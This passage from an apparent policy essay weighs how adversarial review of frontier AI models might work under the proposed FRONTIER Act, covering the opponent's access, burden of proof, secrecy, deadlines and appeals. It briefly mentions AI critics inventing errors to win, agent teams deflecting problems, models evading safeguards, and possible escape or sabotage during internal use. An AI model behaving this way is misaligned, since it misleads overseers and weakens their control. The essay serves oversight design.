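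The law would also have to specify whether the opponent must always object. If it must, the panel will hear the best available case against every system. If the opponent can concede, as Elasky and colleagues' critics could, its objections are more informative, but it may give up after a cursory search. A reasonable compromise would be to require the opponent to search thoroughly and describe the search in writing, but allow it to report that it found no serious fault. The opponent's pay should not depend on winning, because in the mathematics experiments, critics trained to win stopped conceding and sometimes invented errors.

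Whatever the arrangement, one named person or office should probably be responsible for opposing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the reason was that agents in a team did less checking and ignored or deflected problems more often. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, but having the agents criticise each other did not reliably help. This evidence is only suggestive for government officials, but a panel that expects all its members to be critical may have the same difficulty.

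The FRONTIER Act might let the Commerce Department require an opponent without another law. The department would set minimum requirements for evaluators' assessments, and could require each assessment to include a risk case written by people who had not worked on the rest of it. It could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. Hashim says Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators, so Congress would have to write any requirement for an opponent into the law.

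### What the opponent may see

An opponent who sees only the developer's published argument is cheap and poses no security risk, but can attack little more than the argument's logic. The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to give evaluators unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Evaluators would have to report any important limits on their access.

The weakness is that the evaluator has to ask, and may not know what to ask for. A law could instead require developers to hand over every result that counts against their safety claim, much as American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. This would help most when the opponent has little information of its own. But a developer might interpret the duty narrowly, or bury an important result among thousands of trivial ones.

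A developer might also avoid running tests that could produce bad news. LawAI identifies this problem in California's current law, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. A company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The opponent would therefore need the power to order tests as well as see existing results. LawAI also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony after an incident, and wants developers to preserve the evidence for five years.

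Each extra person with access increases the risk of leaks, and a stolen model could be more dangerous than the fault the opponent was looking for. Reviewing material on the developer's premises reduces the risk but slows the work. The rules could set different access terms for different types of material, since an opponent usually needs test results, logs and the ability to run the model, but seldom needs to take away a copy.

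A registry could also give opponents clues. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) proposes requiring developers to tell the government how they built their most advanced models, which tests they had run and what they knew about the risks. If one company reported that its model could evade a common safeguard, an opponent with access to the registry would know to ask whether a competitor's similar model could do the same. That would turn some private information into correlated information, and contests worked better in the laboratory when information was correlated.

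### Who decides

A single official can act quickly, and voters know whom to blame. Speed could matter a great deal if a model were helping someone make a weapon. But an official may act for political reasons or without understanding the evidence well.

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law. Anthropic blocked access for all users, and the Cato Institute complained that the government had given no public explanation. Without published reasons, outsiders had little way to judge whether the order was justified.

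A court would be more independent and is used to hearing two sides, but its judges are generalists and may not recognise a poor test. If they had to decide every technical question without deferring to anyone, the lawyers would bear a heavy burden in explaining the science. This approach might work for a narrow question, such as whether a company withheld a test result, but it might work much less well for deciding whether the test measured the right ability.

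A board of technical and legal experts would understand more and could question both sides. Members would be hard to find, since many of the best-qualified people have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or have already taken a public position. People from neighbouring fields, such as computer security and nuclear safety, would have fewer ties but know less about AI. If each member wrote down an opinion before discussing the case, the board would be less likely to follow its most confident member.

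The board would need staff, and the FRONTIER Act already provides little for the government side. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism. The bill introduces the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the evaluators, in its list of definitions.

AI systems could do some of the work, such as checking calculations or acting as extra judges. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares them with expert agencies, to which legislatures delegate limited tasks under procedural rules. Caputo suggests that an AI system could research a risk threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. The final decision on a release seems at least as important as the threshold, so it may also need an accountable person.

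### Who has to prove what

If the developer has the burden of proof, a gap in its evidence is enough to stop the developer. Placing the burden there makes sense because the developer has most of the evidence and can produce more. It also makes the opponent's job manageable, since an opponent with limited time is more likely to find an untested assumption than to prove that a system is dangerous. The DeepMind reviewers, for example, found many gaps but did not show that the model could cause severe harm.

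However, nobody can prove that a general-purpose system is safe in every use. An opponent could always name another untested danger, and a cautious regulator might never approve anything. A government that disliked a company could also keep calling its evidence insufficient. Putting the burden on the government instead protects against both problems, because it then has to identify a real danger before it restricts a business.

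Requiring an imminent danger goes further. A critic might show that a developer's tests could not have detected a dangerous ability. This would be a good reason to delay a release until someone ran better tests, but it would not show that a catastrophe was imminent. Under either American proposal, the government could lose even though the critic was right.

The standard of proof is a separate choice. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe, *M* the cost of missing an unsafe system and *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

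*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

If blocking a safe system is as bad as allowing an unsafe one, the regulator should block only systems that are more likely than not to be unsafe. If allowing an unsafe system is nine times as bad, the regulator should block any system with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Requiring the government to prove danger on the balance of probabilities therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept where many lives were at stake. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but legislators can still decide which mistake they most want to avoid.

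The burden could also shift during the case. The opponent would first have to identify a specific fault and offer some evidence for it, and the developer would then have to answer. US nuclear licensing has used a similar first step to exclude vague objections. An opponent without access to the evidence might never get past this step, so the rule would be fair only if the opponent got that access first.

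The law might also treat a new model differently from one that people already use. Blocking a model before release mainly deprives users of something they don't yet have, so there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. Suddenly suspending a model after release could disrupt hospitals or businesses, and the government should have to give stronger reasons for doing it. To keep developers from avoiding the stricter rule by releasing early, the regulator would need to treat a model released without review as if it were still new.

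### What stays secret

Hadfield would keep the registry's contents confidential because its purpose is to inform the government, not the public. A published account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might be useful to people who want to make one. Companies also want to protect their methods from competitors, and may write more candidly if only the government will read what they write.

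But secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to notice a weak review. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a summary of each assessment and a copy with sensitive passages removed. Federal and participating state officials could challenge an excessive redaction, but journalists and researchers could not. The bill also exempts the assessments from freedom of information requests.

One solution is to give the opponent access to everything and let the public see less, as the American surveillance court does with its outside lawyers. The regulator would publish the opponent's main objections and its own answer to each, leaving out only dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Some objections would make little sense without those details, so the public would still have to trust the opponent, but it would at least know that an objection existed and whether the regulator had accepted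 it.

The opponent may also need to keep its exact test questions secret from the developer until the tests are over, because the developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. But the developer would need to see the questions eventually to show that a test was unfair. The opponent could disclose the questions it relied on after the tests, though it would then have to write new ones for the next model.

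### How long it takes

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model without waiting for an evaluator. They would publish a report on the model by the day of release, but the evaluator's next regular assessment might be months away. Releasing first gives users the benefits sooner and lets reviewers learn from actual use, as METR did with Anthropic's models.

A review before release is more valuable when a mistake would be hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the regulator can still act after release. Hadfield suggests requiring commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, so that suspending its registration would quickly stop its use.

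Neither approach is enough for risks that arise inside the company. A developer may use a new model for its own research long before release, and an escape or an act of sabotage could happen during that time. An opponent would therefore have to start work when the company first puts the model to serious internal use.

The review also needs a deadline, or an opponent could block a model by asking more and more questions. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could have done the same amount of work in roughly three weeks if they had worked full time. That figure helps estimate the effort a review takes, but it doesn't show that three weeks is enough for a good one, because the reviewers had little access to the company and might have needed longer with more evidence to read.

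If a model goes ahead when the deadline passes, the developer gains by handing over documents late. Stopping the clock while the developer owes documents would deal with this. If the model instead stays blocked after the deadline, the opponent gains by asking for more documents. Letting the decision-maker refuse unnecessary requests would reduce that incentive.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act have much tighter deadlines. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would expire on day 45, leaving five days to issue a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Requiring renewal would prevent officials from leaving a block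 in place because they forgot about it, but it could also make them repeat a difficult argument four times a year when the facts had not changed.

### What happens on appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or otherwise an abuse of the Secretary's power. The order would normally stay in force during the case. Caputo explains that in this kind of review, judges who know less than the agency can still check that officials gave their true reasons and considered all the evidence, even if they cannot tell whether the decision was scientifically correct.

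This is fairly quick, and it stops a generalist judge from substituting a guess for an expert's opinion. But an official can give careful reasons for a bad decision, and the court could reject a sound decision because the official explained it poorly. Deciding the whole question afresh, as Anthropic's draft requires, protects a developer better against a hostile government. It also makes the earlier technical work count for less and gives a developer with expensive lawyers two chances to win.

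In either case, the law has to say who can appeal. The FRONTIER Act provides for challenges to emergency orders but gives nobody a specific right to challenge a decision not to issue one. An official who wanted to avoid going to court would therefore have a reason not to issue an order against a model they had doubts about.

Giving the opponent a right of appeal would correct this imbalance, and consumer advocates already have that right in many states. But an opponent could use repeated appeals to delay every release. The law could instead allow an appeal only if the decision-maker had failed to answer a specific, serious objection. The court could then send the case back for an answer within a fixed time, and could pause the release if the objection concerned irreversible harm.
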